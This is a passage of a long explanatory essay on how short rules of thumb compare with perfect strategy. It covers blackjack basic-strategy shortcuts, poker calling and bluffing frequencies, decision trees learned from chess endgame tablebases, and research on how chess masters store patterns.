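| Never risk a bust | 1 | 8.04 | −47% |
| Copy the dealer | 1 | 5.64 | 0% |
| Stand on 16 or more | 1 | 5.17 | 9% |
| Copy the dealer, but stand on hard 12–16 against 2–6 | 2 | 2.7 | 57% |
| Shackleford's rules for drawing and standing only | 4 | 2.4 | 64% |
| The same, with doubling | 5 | 1.3 | 85% |
| All of Shackleford's rules | 6 | 0.9 | 92% |
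| Full table | 241 entries | 0.54 | 100% |

At about 50 hands an hour, a player who copies the dealer loses, on average, two and a half bets an hour more than one who follows the full table. A single exception to copying the dealer closes more than half of that gap, and the doubling rule closes another fifth. A player who follows all six rules loses about one bet more every five hours than one who follows the full table.

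The six rules differ from the Dutch table in 40 of its 240 yes-or-no cells, or 17%, but lose only 8% of the gap. Of the 40 errors, 31 concern pairs, and any particular pair below tens turns up once in 169 hands. In some other cells, the choice hardly matters. With a hard 16 against a ten, the wrong choice costs a thousandth of a bet, and Seamplex needed 20 million simulated hands to find that drawing is better. Blackjack situations vary greatly in importance, which makes a short list of rules much more effective than it would be if they all mattered equally, as the earlier calculation for 1,000 patternless situations assumed.

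Some of the remaining loss comes from using American advice at a Dutch table. American dealers take a second card, face down, at the start of the hand, and Dutch dealers do not, which changes the odds of splitting against a ten or an ace. Under Dutch rules, always splitting nines is slightly worse than never splitting them, so removing the word "nines" would improve the six rules.

The rules can also be misread because Easy Vegas numbers them and puts standing on 12 to 16 before splitting. Someone who always applies the first rule that fits will stand on two eights against a 6, because they make a hard 16, instead of splitting them. That player loses about 0.1 points more. Most people probably take "split eights" as an exception to the general rule, as the writer intended, but a computer program would apply the rules in order.

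Easy Vegas also explains why the player should stand when the dealer shows a low card. A dealer showing a 6 might have a ten underneath, which makes 16, and then draw another ten and bust. The story is easy to remember and suggests the right action, although only four cards in thirteen count as ten. The dealer busts just 36% to 44% of the time in these hands, but Easy Vegas reports that experienced players and even card counters often believe a bust is likely. Evidently, a player can be wrong about the odds and still play the hand correctly. The field study *A heuristic based on transparently false likelihoods improves gamblers' expected value*, based on a year and a half among blackjack players, describes another rule of thumb of this kind.

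Few casino players do as badly as someone who copies the dealer. *Blackjack Win Percentage* puts the expected loss at roughly 5.5% for copying the dealer, 1.4% for an average player and zero for the basic strategy, under more generous game rules than the Dutch ones. If following the six rules also loses half a point more than the basic strategy there, it closes 91% of the gap for the player who copies the dealer but only 64% for the average player. There is still plenty to teach, since casino players depart a long way from the best strategy (Schiller and Gobet, 2012, *A comparison between cognitive and AI models of blackjack strategy learning*).

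Shackleford thought his short list cost too much. In a text reproduced on the page *Basic Blackjack Table*, he puts its cost at 0.53 points under liberal Las Vegas rules, and he counts seven rules where Easy Vegas has six. In 2009 he replaced it with a table of 21 cells that costs only 0.14 points, or one bet in about twelve hours of play. The full table has 250 cells by his count. Going from seven rules to 21 cells therefore recovers 0.39 points, and going from 21 cells to 250 recovers the remaining 0.14.

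### A rule about the bet

All these figures assume that the player always bets the same amount. Players who vary their bets can do much better, and the advice they need can also be short. Thorp, in *A Favorable Strategy for Twenty-One*, calculated that the player of a single-deck game has an expected loss of 0.21% with a complete deck but an expected gain of 3.29% once all the fives are gone. His simplest winning strategy was to bet the minimum while any five remained and a large amount afterwards. The player needs a second table for hands without fives, and this situation arises in only 3.5% to 10% of deals, but the expected gains from the large bets more than cover the small losses in between.

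In van der Genugten's results for the six-deck Dutch game, most of the available skill is in the betting. A player who follows the basic strategy and always bets the minimum loses about 0.005 of that bet per hand. Playing the cards perfectly reduces the loss to 0.004. Keeping to the basic strategy but choosing the ideal bet each time, up to 50 times the minimum, turns the loss into a gain of 0.08. The six rules therefore close almost none of the gap to the best a blackjack player can do, even though they close 92% of the gap in playing the cards.

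Although the dealer's play never adapts, casinos changed their rules after Thorp's discovery. Dutch dealers may also reshuffle earlier when card counters join the table, which gives the counters fewer cards to count. Van der Genugten warns that a winning strategy for one version of the game loses in another.

### Rules found by search

Shackleford's lists draw on years of experience. De Mesentier Silva, Isaksen and colleagues (2016), in *Generating heuristics for novice players*, instead used programs to search for blackjack rules that a novice could easily understand and apply. The rules could take the form of a short decision list or a *fast-and-frugal tree*, a series of questions in which each answer can lead directly to a decision. For example, a player might first check whether their total is at least 17, stand if it is, and look at the dealer's card only if it isn't.

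They compared four search methods. RIPPER, a standard algorithm, learns if-then rules from examples with known answers. It adds conditions to a rule, then removes those that don't help. Exhaustive-greedy search tries every possible statement, keeps the best, and then looks for the statement that improves it most. Genetic programming starts with random rule lists, then repeatedly alters and recombines the ones that play best. Axis-aligned search changes one part of a list at a time. All four found compact lists that played well, and axis-aligned search did particularly well.

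Greedy search can go wrong when rules depend on one another. In van der Genugten's simulations, the best single threshold is to stand on 16 or more. Once the player has a separate rule for low dealer cards, the best threshold for the other cards is 17. A method that never revises its first rule would keep the threshold at 16. Writers of advice face the same problem if they add exceptions to an old maxim without reconsidering the maxim.

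*The Many AI Challenges of Hearthstone* (Hoover, Togelius and colleagues, 2019), written partly by two members of the 2016 team, summarises this work and reports that as few as five rules could lead to almost optimal blackjack. That is better than five of Shackleford's rules, which close 85% of the gap, but it is not implausible, since a program can choose its conditions freely and isn't limited to rules people already know. The 2019 paper calls genetic programming the most successful approach, whereas the 2016 paper singles out axis-aligned search. The difference may arise because the 2019 remark covers poker as well as blackjack.

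*Generating beginner heuristics for simple texas hold'em* (de Mesentier Silva, Togelius and colleagues, 2018) took the team's work from blackjack to Texas hold'em, a poker game in which each player has two private cards and can combine them with up to five shared cards. Players bet before any shared cards appear, again after the first three (the *flop*), and after each of the last two. A companion paper, *Generating Novice Heuristics for Post-Flop Poker* (de Mesentier Silva, Togelius and colleagues, 2018), covers the rounds after the flop in the two-player game with fixed bet sizes. It again uses fast-and-frugal trees but needs a richer language for the conditions. Before the flop, a rule can refer to just the player's two cards, but afterwards those cards may be excellent or worthless depending on the shared cards.

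Hoover and colleagues say that simple rules reached at least novice level in hold'em. That is a much weaker claim than "almost optimal". There is more to learn in poker than in blackjack, and an opponent can study a player's simple rules and exploit them.

### One threshold before the flop

One way to shorten poker advice is to remove decisions from the game. The poker writer David Sklansky did this with his "System", meant for a novice in a no-limit tournament, where players may bet all their chips at any time. The novice either moves all in before the flop or folds. A player who is all in has no more decisions, so the novice needs no advice about the flop, later bets or reading an opponent, and experts cannot use their greater skill in the later rounds.

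There are 169 kinds of starting hand if we ignore which particular suits the cards have: 13 pairs, 78 combinations of two ranks in the same suit, and 78 in different suits. A list of the hands worth playing takes at most 169 bits. If writer and reader already agree on how the hands rank, the writer only needs to name the weakest one to play. That gives 170 possible messages, counting "never play", so seven and a half bits are enough.

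A threshold like this is very close to the best play in one important situation. In 2015 Michael Bowling and colleagues at the University of Alberta announced that they had essentially solved heads-up limit hold'em, the two-player version with fixed bet sizes. The game has 3.16 × 10^17 possible states. Their program, Cepheus, plays so close to an equilibrium strategy that no opponent could expect to profit against it in a lifetime. Newall (2018), in *Heads-up limit hold'em poker is solved*, a commentary on their article, compares Cepheus's opening play with that of Matt Hawrilenko, a professional whom many considered the best at this game.

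Before the game was solved, experts held that raising is generally better than calling and that a player should treat many hands alike to avoid giving away information. For the first player's opening decision, these principles suggest raising with every hand above some threshold and folding the rest. If the opponent re-raises, the first player always calls. Folding would give up too much of the pot to save the amount of a call, and another raise would achieve little because a skilled opponent won't fold.

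Hawrilenko followed this plan over 1,000 hands of a 2008 match against Polaris, an earlier Alberta program. The percentages below show how often each player chose each action.

| First player | Raise | Call | Fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawrilenko, 2008 | 86.8 | 0 | 13.2 |
| Polaris, 2008 | 85.0 | 2.4 | 12.6 |
| Cepheus, 2015 | 82.54 | 0.06 | 17.4 |

After a re-raise, Hawrilenko called every time and Polaris called 83.6% of the time. Cepheus calls more than 99% of the time. Polaris, the weaker of the two programs, has the most complicated opening strategy of the three. Neil Burch, one of the solution's authors, thinks the rare cases in which Cepheus departs from the simple plan are probably noise from an incomplete calculation.

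Hawrilenko's threshold still differs from Cepheus's. If both rank the hands in the same way, they treat about one hand in 23 differently. An expert found the right form of the rule without a solution, but the seven and a half bits that specify the threshold were slightly wrong. Newall compares how often the players raised, not how much they won, so the cost of this error is unknown. The plan also covers only the first player's decisions in the first round. *Computing Human-Understandable Strategies* (Ganzfried and Yusuf, 2016) quotes the Alberta team's figure of 6 terabytes to store the average strategy during the calculation, nearly all of it for later rounds.

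The same advice doesn't carry over well to other forms of poker. Entering the pot by just calling is known as *limping*, and the professional Phil Gordon tells his readers that "Limping is for Losers" in every game, in every tournament and at every stake. Cepheus almost never limps. But Ganzfried and Chiswick (2019), in *Most Important Fundamental Rule of Poker Strategy*, note that some very strong no-limit players, including a program called Claudico (Latin for "I limp"), do limp.

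### How often to call

Poker players also need advice for the opposite situation, in which an opponent bets and they must call or fold. Suppose the pot contains P and the opponent bets b with a hand that cannot win if called. If the player calls with probability c, the opponent loses b with probability c and wins P the rest of the time, for an average profit of

(1 − c)P − cb = P − c(b + P).

This is zero when c = P/(b + P), which players call the *minimum defence frequency*. A player who calls less often than this lets the opponent profit from betting with every worthless hand. The player has to call half the time against a bet the size of the pot, and two-thirds of the time against a bet of half the pot.

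The formula also shows why moving all in with deep stacks is weak. A player who bluffs with a bet of 20 times the pot loses money if opponents call more than once in 21 times. Opponents can therefore wait for very strong hands and still make the weakest all-in bets unprofitable. Novices who follow a System of this kind need to avoid bad hands or keep their stacks small compared with the pot.

A similar argument gives the right number of bluffs. A caller risks b to win P + b. If the bettor makes x bluffs for every bet with a winning hand, the caller breaks even when x(P + b) = b, so x = b/(P + b). Ganzfried and Yusuf give an example where these numbers appear exactly. Two players each put in 50 cents and receive one card from a deck numbered 1 to 10. The first may bet up to $3 in steps of ten cents, and the second may only call or fold. In equilibrium, the first player bets $1.80 with a 10,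 60 cents with a 9, 30 cents with an 8 and 10 cents with a 7. The first player checks (bets nothing) with 3 to 6, always bluffs with a 1, and bluffs about a third of the time with a 2.

One sentence about the ratio of bluffs to good hands explains most of the odd-looking bluffing probabilities in the published strategy, although the reader still has to learn which cards go with which bet. With a 1, for instance, the player bets $1.80 with probability 0.643, which is 1.80/2.80. The player bets 60 cents with probability 0.266 when holding a 1 and 0.109 when holding a 2, and these add up to 0.375, which is 0.60/1.60. The smaller bets fit the same pattern.

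The minimum defence frequency doesn't account for how good the player's cards are likely to be. If the opponent always has a 10 and the player always has a 1, calling half the time makes no sense. Ganzfried and Chiswick correct the formula with the opponent's *range advantage*, which is the probability that the opponent's card is higher plus half the probability that the cards are equal. It is 0.5 when neither side has an advantage and 1 when the opponent always wins.

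They generated random pairs of card distributions for another ten-card game, 100,000 for each of three bet sizes (half the pot, three-quarters of the pot and the whole pot). They solved every game and then looked for simple formulas that predict how often the second player calls in equilibrium. In the table, MDF is the minimum defence frequency and RA is the range advantage. The last column is the root mean squared error, which is roughly how far a formula is usually off.

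| Formula for how often to call | Mean squared error | Typical error, percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MDF | 0.0086 | 9.3 |
| 0.904 MDF + 0.014 | 0.0068 | 8.2 |
| 0.904 MDF − 0.495 RA + 0.261 | 0.0030 | 5.5 |
| MDF or MDF − 0.5 RA + 0.25, whichever is smaller | 0.0032 | 5.7 |
| The same, but 1 − RA if RA is above 0.75 | 0.0024 | 4.9 |
| A quadratic formula with six coefficients | 0.0015 | 3.8 |

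Ganzfried and Chiswick recommend the version with round coefficients and no extra case, which they call the "100–50–25 MIN rule" and describe as the most important fundamental rule of poker strategy. For example, if the opponent bets the pot with a range advantage of 0.8, the player should call 0.5 − 0.4 + 0.25 = 35% of the time. The rule reduces the mean squared error by 63% and the root mean squared error by 39%.

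Rounding the coefficients barely hurts performance, provided the player never calls more often than the minimum defence frequency. The extra case for large range advantages seems more important than its small average effect suggests. If the opponent's card is always higher, the player has no chance of winning, yet the recommended rule still has them call a pot-sized bet a quarter of the time, while the longer version correctly has them never call.

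These errors measure calling frequency, not money. A player could call as often as the equilibrium strategy requires and still call with the wrong hands. The target rate is also sometimes arbitrary, because in some of the games the first player never bets in equilibrium, and the second player can plan to call at many rates without giving the first player a reason to start betting.

The 100–50–25 rule is short because it leaves the hardest part, estimating the range advantage at the table, to the reader. With the linear formula, an error of 0.1 in that estimate changes the answer by about five percentage points, nearly as much as the formula's own typical error. If a reader's estimates are typically off by 0.15, in a random direction, the correction does no better than the plain minimum defence frequency.

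### Rules an opponent can read

Ganzfried and Yusuf looked for advice on betting rather than calling. They solved 100,000 random versions of their game and trained decision trees to predict the equilibrium bet. The player may know the two card distributions but has no computer at the table, so the advice has to work for many distributions. A player could instead memorise some solved games and copy the most similar one. This gave low errors even with relatively few examples, but the player would have to compare each new game with all of them. Ganzfried and Yusuf also doubted that this amounted to understanding, so they preferred trees. Deeper trees made smaller errors, but the number of branches grew exponentially with depth.

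They extracted two rules from a decision tree with four questions. Under the "80-20 Rule", a player whose hand beats between 20% and 80% of the opponent's possible hands should check or make an extremely small bet. Under the "All-In Rule", a player should bet everything with a hand that beats 95% of the opponent's possible hands, as long as at least 10% of the opponent's hands are strong. Both rules are easy to remember but only approximate. For example, when all ten cards are equally likely, a player with a 10 satisfies the All-In Rule, yet the equilibrium bet is $1.80 out of a possible $3.

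A more serious problem is that neither rule mentions bluffing. A player who makes large bets only with excellent cards shows the opponent when to fold. Ganzfried and Yusuf warn that using one bet size for weak hands and another for strong hands makes a player very easy to exploit. They suspect that trees that predict the strategy for all ten cards together would do better if judged by full exploitability. They measured how far the predicted bets were from equilibrium and left exploitability for later work.

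One of the paper's examples is simple enough to calculate. The pot is $1, and the first player can bet $3 or nothing. This player has a 10 or a 1 with equal probability, while the second player always has a 5. Betting with a 10 is clearly right, so the only question is how often to bluff with a 1. The formula b/(P + b), where b is the bet and P is the pot, gives a bluffing frequency of 3/4. The figures below are the first player's average winnings in dollars, including the pot.

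| With a 1, the player | Opponent always folds | Opponent always calls | Opponent replies as well as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never bluffs | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Always bluffs | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Bluffs three times in four | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Never bluffing and always bluffing both have an exploitability of 37.5 cents, more than a third of the pot. An opponent who has noticed the pattern folds to a player who never bluffs and calls one who always does. Bluffing at random three times in four leaves no such pattern to exploit, and the advice is at most a few words longer. The player does need a way to randomise, because people who try to act at random tend to fall into patterns. One way is to look at a watch and bluff unless the second hand is in the last quarter of the dial.

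The safe equilibrium strategy wins less against a bad opponent than other strategies can. Against someone who always calls, a player who never bluffs collects an average of $2.00 a hand, including the pot, while the equilibrium player collects only $0.875. A beginner at a table of people who hate to fold would do much better with "never bluff" than with equilibrium advice, at least until the others caught on. Newall lists the ability to adjust to opponents' mistakes as one of the advantages human experts still have over Cepheus.

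Exploiting a rule also takes time and attention. In this example, an opponent who calls every time and sees the cards can easily discover that a player always bluffs, but one who always folds never finds out. A novice who plays each opponent for only an hour may never lose as much as a predictable strategy could eventually cost. If the same advice is published in a popular book, however, any opponent can learn the rule by reading it.

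## Chess endgames: turning perfect tables into rules a person can use

Poker rules lose some of their value when opponents read them, but chess has no hidden information, so an opponent who knows a player's rules gains nothing as long as every move the rules recommend keeps the win. Researchers can also test advice more accurately in endgames, when few pieces remain. Computers have solved every position in many endgames, so a short set of rules can be compared with perfect play instead of an engine's evaluation.

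### Working backwards from checkmate

A *tablebase* lists the result of perfect play for every position of one endgame. The program that builds it starts from the checkmates and works backwards. For example, in the endgame of king and rook against a lone king, Black is checkmated if White's king is on b6, the rook is on h8 and Black's king is on b8 (squares are named by column, a to h, and row, 1 to 8). If the rook is still on h7 and it is White's turn, White wins in one move by playing the rook to h8. If the rook is on h7 but Black's king is on a8 and it is Black's turn, the king's only legal move is to b8. That leads to the previous position, so Black is lost here too. If White's king is on c6 instead and it is White's turn, White wins in two moves by first moving the king to b6.

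The program applies this reasoning to every position in repeated passes. A position with White to move is won if at least one move leads to a position lost for Black. A position with Black to move is lost if Black has a legal move and every such move leads to a win for White. When a pass adds no new wins or losses, White cannot force a win from any position that remains.

Michie and Hayes-Michie (1988), in *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement*, list 29,568 positions for king and queen against king, after using symmetry to remove duplicates. Each further piece multiplies the number by about 64, and two bishops against a knight (five pieces with the kings) has about 121 million. An endgame table gives a player the best move and the number of moves left, but no plan and no reason for the move.

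### What a rule costs

Chess teachers explain how to finish the rook ending with a rule along these lines: "With the enemy king trapped on the edge, check if the kings face each other; otherwise, move the rook and wait." The rule is 21 words long and incomplete, since White's king may first have to come closer. Suppose White's king is on b6, the rook on h7 and Black's king on a8, with White to move. The table's move is rook to h8, which is mate. The kings do not face each other, so a player following the rule waits with the rook on g7. Black has to play to b8, and the rook mates on g8, so White still wins, one move later than with the table's move.

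Players seldom mind such delays. They matter when a win is very long, because a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or a pawn move.

King and pawn against king is harder, and the danger here is throwing away the win. White wins by getting the pawn to the eighth row, where it becomes a queen. Shapiro (1983), in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems*, summarises how a respected textbook by Averbakh and Maizelis treats this endgame using two ideas. The first is the square of the pawn. A pawn on e5 has three steps to go, so the player imagines a square with one side running from e5 to e8. If Black's king can step into that square on its turn, it will usually catch the pawn. The second idea is critical squares, which for a pawn on e4 are d6, e6 and f6. Once White's king reaches one of them, White wins no matter whose turn it is.

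The advice for winning with king and pawn against king fits in thirty words: "Run the pawn if the black king cannot catch it. Otherwise, put your king on a square two ranks ahead of the pawn, on its file or a neighbouring one." (Files are columns and ranks are rows.) The advice is wrong for pawns on the edge of the board and incomplete for advanced pawns. The textbook adds about a dozen examples. Shapiro considered its explanation complete for a human player but not for a programmer, who has to settle every exception.

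Tim Niblett, an Edinburgh researcher, wrote a fuller version with seven rules that together determine whether White can win from any given position with White to move. A player can use such rules to avoid mistakes by checking whether the position would still be won after each possible move. But they do not guarantee progress, because White could follow the rules and still move the king back and forth between two winning positions forever.

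### The human window

Part of the pawn ending is deciding whether the pawn can reach the eighth row without White's king moving again. Shapiro's thesis lets us compare three ways of deciding this. A table needs an entry for each of the 83,622 legal positions with Black to move. A simple search needs no table, but has to look nine single moves ahead and may examine 30,000 positions. A decision tree gives the same answers with eight yes-or-no questions, such as whether Black can take the pawn at once and whether Black's king can get in front of it.

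No one can memorise the table or carry out the search, but a person might manage the tree. Donald Michie, who led the Edinburgh research on machine learning in chess, called the range of memory and calculation that people can handle the *human window*. By Shapiro's test, a rule is "brain-compatible" if a person can understand it and check it mentally against any example.

Even a short set of rules can be incomprehensible to people. In 1977 Don Beal wrote a decision table of 48 rules that correctly separated the wins from the draws in the pawn ending, but people who inspected it could not understand it. Max Bramer's program from the same year used about 20 rules based on recognisable patterns to choose White's best move. Bramer was both the chess expert and the programmer, so he could write the rules in terms he already used when playing.

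Special cases can also make rules too complex for people to use. Two of the eight questions about the running pawn deal only with oddities at the edge of the board. Without them, the tree shrinks from 17 nodes (questions and answers) to 13 and is still right in 99.998% of positions. Shapiro suggested leaving such exceptions out of rules meant for people, who can work out the rare failures another way.

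### Trees that nobody could read

In 1979 Ross Quinlan published ID3, a program that learns decision trees from examples. Someone describes each position by attributes, such as the distance between the kings, and supplies the correct answer. ID3 builds a tree from a small sample, looks for positions outside the sample that the tree gets wrong, adds some of them to the sample and builds a new tree. It stops when it finds no more errors. If it has checked every position, the tree is as accurate as the tablebase for the question it answers.

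Quinlan applied ID3 to seven problems of increasing difficulty from the ending of king and rook against king and knight. In *Structured and Unstructured Induction with EDAGs*, Gaines redraws the decision tree for the third problem. The tree covers 647 combinations of seven attributes and has 20 leaves, each labelled "safe" or "lost". Answering "safe" every time would be right for 613 of the 647 combinations.

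Gaines reduced the tree to a single sentence. Black is safe unless Black's king, the knight and the rook are in line, the rook bears on both of the others, and two distance conditions hold. The first is that Black's king is three squares from the knight or White's king is next to the knight. The second is that Black's king is at least two squares from the rook or White's king is next to the rook.

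These distances make sense to a chess player. A black king three squares away is too far off to guard the knight, and a white king beside the knight makes guarding it useless. A black king next to the rook could capture the rook unless the white king protects it. The whole tree can therefore be summarized in 24 words as something like "A rook that attacks king and knight on one line wins the knight, unless the king can take the rook or guard the knight." The word "guard" covers some of the exceptions. The tree contained the same knowledge, but a reader would have had to work out the idea from its 20 answers.

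Larger trees were harder to turn into rules a person could use. Gaines quotes Michie's account of a decision tree that ID3 derived from every position of a chess endgame. The tree was correct and efficient, but chess experts found it incomprehensible, "just a total blackout".

### Breaking a tree into questions with names

Shapiro's remedy was *structured induction*. An expert divides the problem into named subproblems, a program learns a small tree for each, and the answers become the attributes for a tree one level up. For the pawn ending, Niblett provided five subproblems, such as whether the pawn can run and what to do about a pawn on the edge. Shapiro then compared the resulting six trees with 128 single trees learned from the whole problem.

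| Method for king and pawn against king | Examples in final training sets | Accuracy | Average time per position, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table lookup | None | 100% | 4.5 |
| Single tree | 304 | 100% | 23.9 |
| Six small trees | 62 | 100% | 19.1 |

The time for a single tree is an average over all 128, and 36 of those trees took less time to run than the structured version. Readability therefore added little computing time here, and the small trees needed about a fifth as many examples. They are also fast-and-frugal trees, a form that researchers chose for blackjack because novices can follow it easily.

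Shapiro's second, more ambitious experiment covered positions in which White has a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, against Black's rook, with White to move. He found no discussion of this case in the chess books he consulted, and the masters he asked thought nobody could ever write down a complete set of rules. He built one from instructive examples that people supplied, without using a tablebase. He had used 325 examples when a complete table became available. Checked against it, the rules misjudged only 15 of the 209,718 legal positions, and correcting these errors took two hours.

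This is good evidence that experts can teach more than they can state, since they could supply informative examples of a skill they had been unable to put into rules. The final version has nine small trees with 108 nodes in total, and no tree uses more than seven attributes. (Gaines counts 122 nodes in the version Shapiro published as a book in 1987.)

The top tree has five questions. If White can safely take the rook, White wins. Otherwise, Black avoids defeat if the answer to any of the other four questions is yes. Shapiro recorded how many positions each question settles, so one can calculate how well a reader would do by stopping early and answering "won" for all remaining positions.

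| Last question asked | Positions misjudged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 79,893 | 61.9% |
| Can Black usefully delay the pawn? | 36,230 | 82.7% |
| Does a black piece control the pawn's last square? | 149 | 99.93% |
| Is White stalemated? | 101 | 99.95% |
| Does Black threaten a delayed skewer? | 0 | 100% |

In a skewer, an attacked king must step aside and expose the piece behind it. In a delayed skewer, Black gives another check first. The tree for the delayed skewer has 13 nodes and decides 101 positions. Dropping it, along with the questions about mate threats, hidden checks and stalemate, would remove 32 of the 108 nodes and cause at most 1,000 errors, or less than 0.5% of all positions. As with the blackjack table, a large part of the text deals with a tiny share of the cases. But this percentage counts every legal position equally, and the positions those 32 nodes handle may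 well come up more often in real games.

The short list also looks simpler in the table than it is, because the single question about delay stands for seven of the nine trees. Even the simplest attributes can be hard to evaluate. For one of them, the program needs 31 statements of code to check whether the rook can safely reach the a-file or the eighth rank. A strong player can see this at a glance, but a beginner would need a lesson on it before they could use the rules.

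Gaines later gave the same descriptions of positions to another learning program, without the expert's division into subproblems. Using rules with exceptions, which could have exceptions of their own, the program found a correct solution about as simple as the structured one. So the expert's division was not essential, but the program still depended on the 36 attributes that people had defined for Shapiro.

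The thesis reports one expert's opinion on whether people could use the rules. Danny Kopec, a former Scottish champion who had supplied many of the examples, compared three styles of explanation the program could give for its verdicts. He preferred the shortest, which left out every test that had not affected the answer, and thought it would be enough for an expert. He already knew the ending and had helped to correct the rules, so his approval is weak evidence of how a weaker player would fare.

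### Two bishops against a knight

Chess players long believed that two bishops could not generally beat a knight. In 1983 Ken Thompson of Bell Laboratories computed the table for this endgame and showed that the bishops nearly always win, if one ignores the fifty-move rule. In the longest win, White needs 66 moves to capture the knight.

John Roycroft set out to learn how. He edited the endgame magazine *EG* and was a world authority on endgames, though not a player of master strength. In an earlier test against a table, he had played the winning side of rook against knight without error. His account, *Expert Against Oracle* (1988), describes two rounds of testing in the new ending. He prepared for the first with very little access to Thompson's table. Before the second, he could consult it freely and see every best move and the number of moves remaining. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that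 he mastered at least part of the ending but could not master all of it.

Roycroft's description of the longest win, which he divided into five phases, shows where the difficulty lay. White first frees a trapped king or bishop, which can take a dozen moves. Over about 14 more moves, White forces Black's king out of the centre, and Black sets up a defence known since 1851, with the knight diagonally next to a corner and the king beside it. White then takes about eight moves to reach one of only four known positions that break this defence for good. White wins the knight in the last phase, which takes about 12 moves.

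A fourth phase comes between these and lasts well over 20 moves, nearly a third of the win. Roycroft calls it "complex, fluid, lengthy and difficult". He says that Black strives for freedom and ends up at the edge of the board, which tells a reader what White should aim for, but he gives no rule for achieving it.

Michie and Hayes-Michie next studied an ending they expected to be even less accessible, queen against two bishops. They sent thirteen masters and analysts a 71-move win from the table and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied. The first saw no particular phases. The second divided the play at moves 5, 24 and 60, and the third at moves 10 and 43, comparing the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen. The second also wondered whether the phases were real or whether people invent them in "translating" the moves. He suspected that there was no organised pattern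 that would let a player find the right manoeuvres in the right order.

Three replies about one sequence of moves are weak evidence. A single perfect game is also poor learning material, because the table gives the fastest win even where a slower one would be much easier to explain. The respondent who doubted the pattern similarly wrote that players need an organised procedure, not the shortest solution.

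In *Learning Long-Term Chess Strategies from Databases*, Sadikov and Bratko (2006) wanted a program that reaches its goals reliably, like an expert, but not necessarily as quickly as possible. Their program divides an endgame into stages with different objectives and learns from the table how to evaluate positions in each stage. Michie likewise argued that breaking a problem into goals and subgoals keeps the result transparent, and that machine learning researchers had neglected this because they were concerned with performance. Sadikov and Bratko's program still searches ahead for moves that score well, so a person would also need an easy way to find moves that serve the current goal.

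### Whether a short method exists

A few pages are enough to describe perfect play in the two-bishops ending, because the rules of chess and the instructions for working backwards from checkmate together determine all 121 million entries. Roycroft lacked a short method that needs little enough calculation to use at the board. His failure does not prove that no such method exists, since a proof would have to rule out every set of concepts a person could learn, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

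Shapiro's result is a reason to be wary of expert pessimism, because he completely described the ending with a pawn on a7, which the masters he consulted had believed was impossible. But his problem was far smaller, and his rules only had to determine whether a position was won. White's difficulties in that ending also tend to be settled within a few moves, whereas the side with the bishops has to make progress for dozens of moves.

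However, Roycroft had the talent and motivation, and he had mastered rook against knight, so his trouble with the bishops suggests that this ending is harder to put into usable form. Still, this was one person's attempt, judged by a severe standard. A method that won in 90 moves instead of 66 would be a great success as an explanation, though it might win few extra games under the fifty-move rule. Human defenders also make mistakes that a table does not, so the five phases may be more useful against them.

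Michie and Hayes-Michie hoped that machines could supply the missing concepts. They describe an early program, CIGOL, learning which positions of king and rook against king are illegal. From two examples with the kings diagonally next to each other, it first proposed a rule that was far too general, and the user rejected it. It then proposed a new relation, labelled "p39", that linked row 4 to row 5 and row 5 to row 6. The user recognised the idea and named it "adjacent". Every chess player already has that concept, but for the fourth phase of the bishops' win, someone would have to recognise and name an idea that no player has yet described.

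Even without a method, the tables produced one short piece of advice, which was to keep trying to win with queen against two bishops. The respondent who doubted that this ending had any pattern thought the table's main contribution was to show that the queen wins unless Black reaches a particular defensive position, known since the eighteenth century. He expected that players who knew this would try to win positions they might once have given up as drawn, and would perhaps sometimes succeed.

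## How much an expert knows: stored patterns and groups of similar situations

Roycroft's trouble with the two bishops may only mean that nobody has found the right concepts for one strange ending. Research on chess masters' memories suggests a more general obstacle. If masters play well because they recognise tens of thousands of arrangements of pieces, a page of advice can convey only a tiny fraction of what they know. This is probably the best reason to doubt that strategic skill compresses well.

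### Five seconds at a chessboard

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot compared how chess masters and weaker players think. Masters considered about as many moves as weaker players and looked about as far ahead, but the moves they considered were better. They could also study a position for a few seconds and then rebuild it almost perfectly from memory.

Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, repeated the memory test with a master, a Class A player (a good amateur) and a beginner. Each saw a position for five seconds and then tried to set it up on an empty board. The table shows how much each player got right on the first attempt.

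| Positions | Master | Class A player | Beginner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle games with 24 to 26 pieces | 16 pieces | 8 pieces | 4 pieces |
| Endgames with 12 to 15 pieces | 8 pieces | 7 pieces | 4 pieces |
| Puzzle-book positions with no exchange under way | 81% | 49% | 33% |

When Chase and Simon placed the pieces at random, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had with real positions. The master evidently did not have a better general memory.

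Chase and Simon's explanation starts from the fact that short-term memory holds only a few items. If a master has room for about five items and remembers 20 pieces, each item must contain four or five pieces. They called these familiar groups *chunks*, and took a pause of two seconds or more between pieces as a sign that the player had moved on to the next chunk. A castled king behind its three pawns may be one chunk to a master and four separate pieces to a beginner.

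One player at each level is a very small sample, but larger experiments have confirmed the main result. They also found that masters keep a small advantage on random boards, probably because a few familiar patterns appear there by chance.

### Where the figure of 50,000 comes from

The usual estimate of how many chunks, or stored patterns, a chess master knows comes from MAPP, a computer program that Herbert Simon and Kevin Gilmartin described in 1973. According to the Chess Programming Wiki, the program selects a conspicuous piece and checks whether the pieces around it form a stored pattern. If they do, it puts a label for the pattern in a short-term memory that holds at most seven labels. It then moves to another piece, and finally uses the labels to rebuild the position. Simon and Gilmartin estimated that recalling positions about as well as a master would require about 50,000 patterns,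 within a range of 10,000 to 100,000.

A pattern such as "Kg1 Pf2 Pg2 Ph2 Nf3" takes about 20 characters, so a list of 50,000 would fill roughly 330 pages. A tighter code needs just under ten bits for each piece, which is one of 12 kinds on one of 64 squares. At that rate, 50,000 patterns of five pieces take 2.4 million bits, compared with 512 bits for the longer version of the blackjack table. The list would still not include what to do about any of the patterns.

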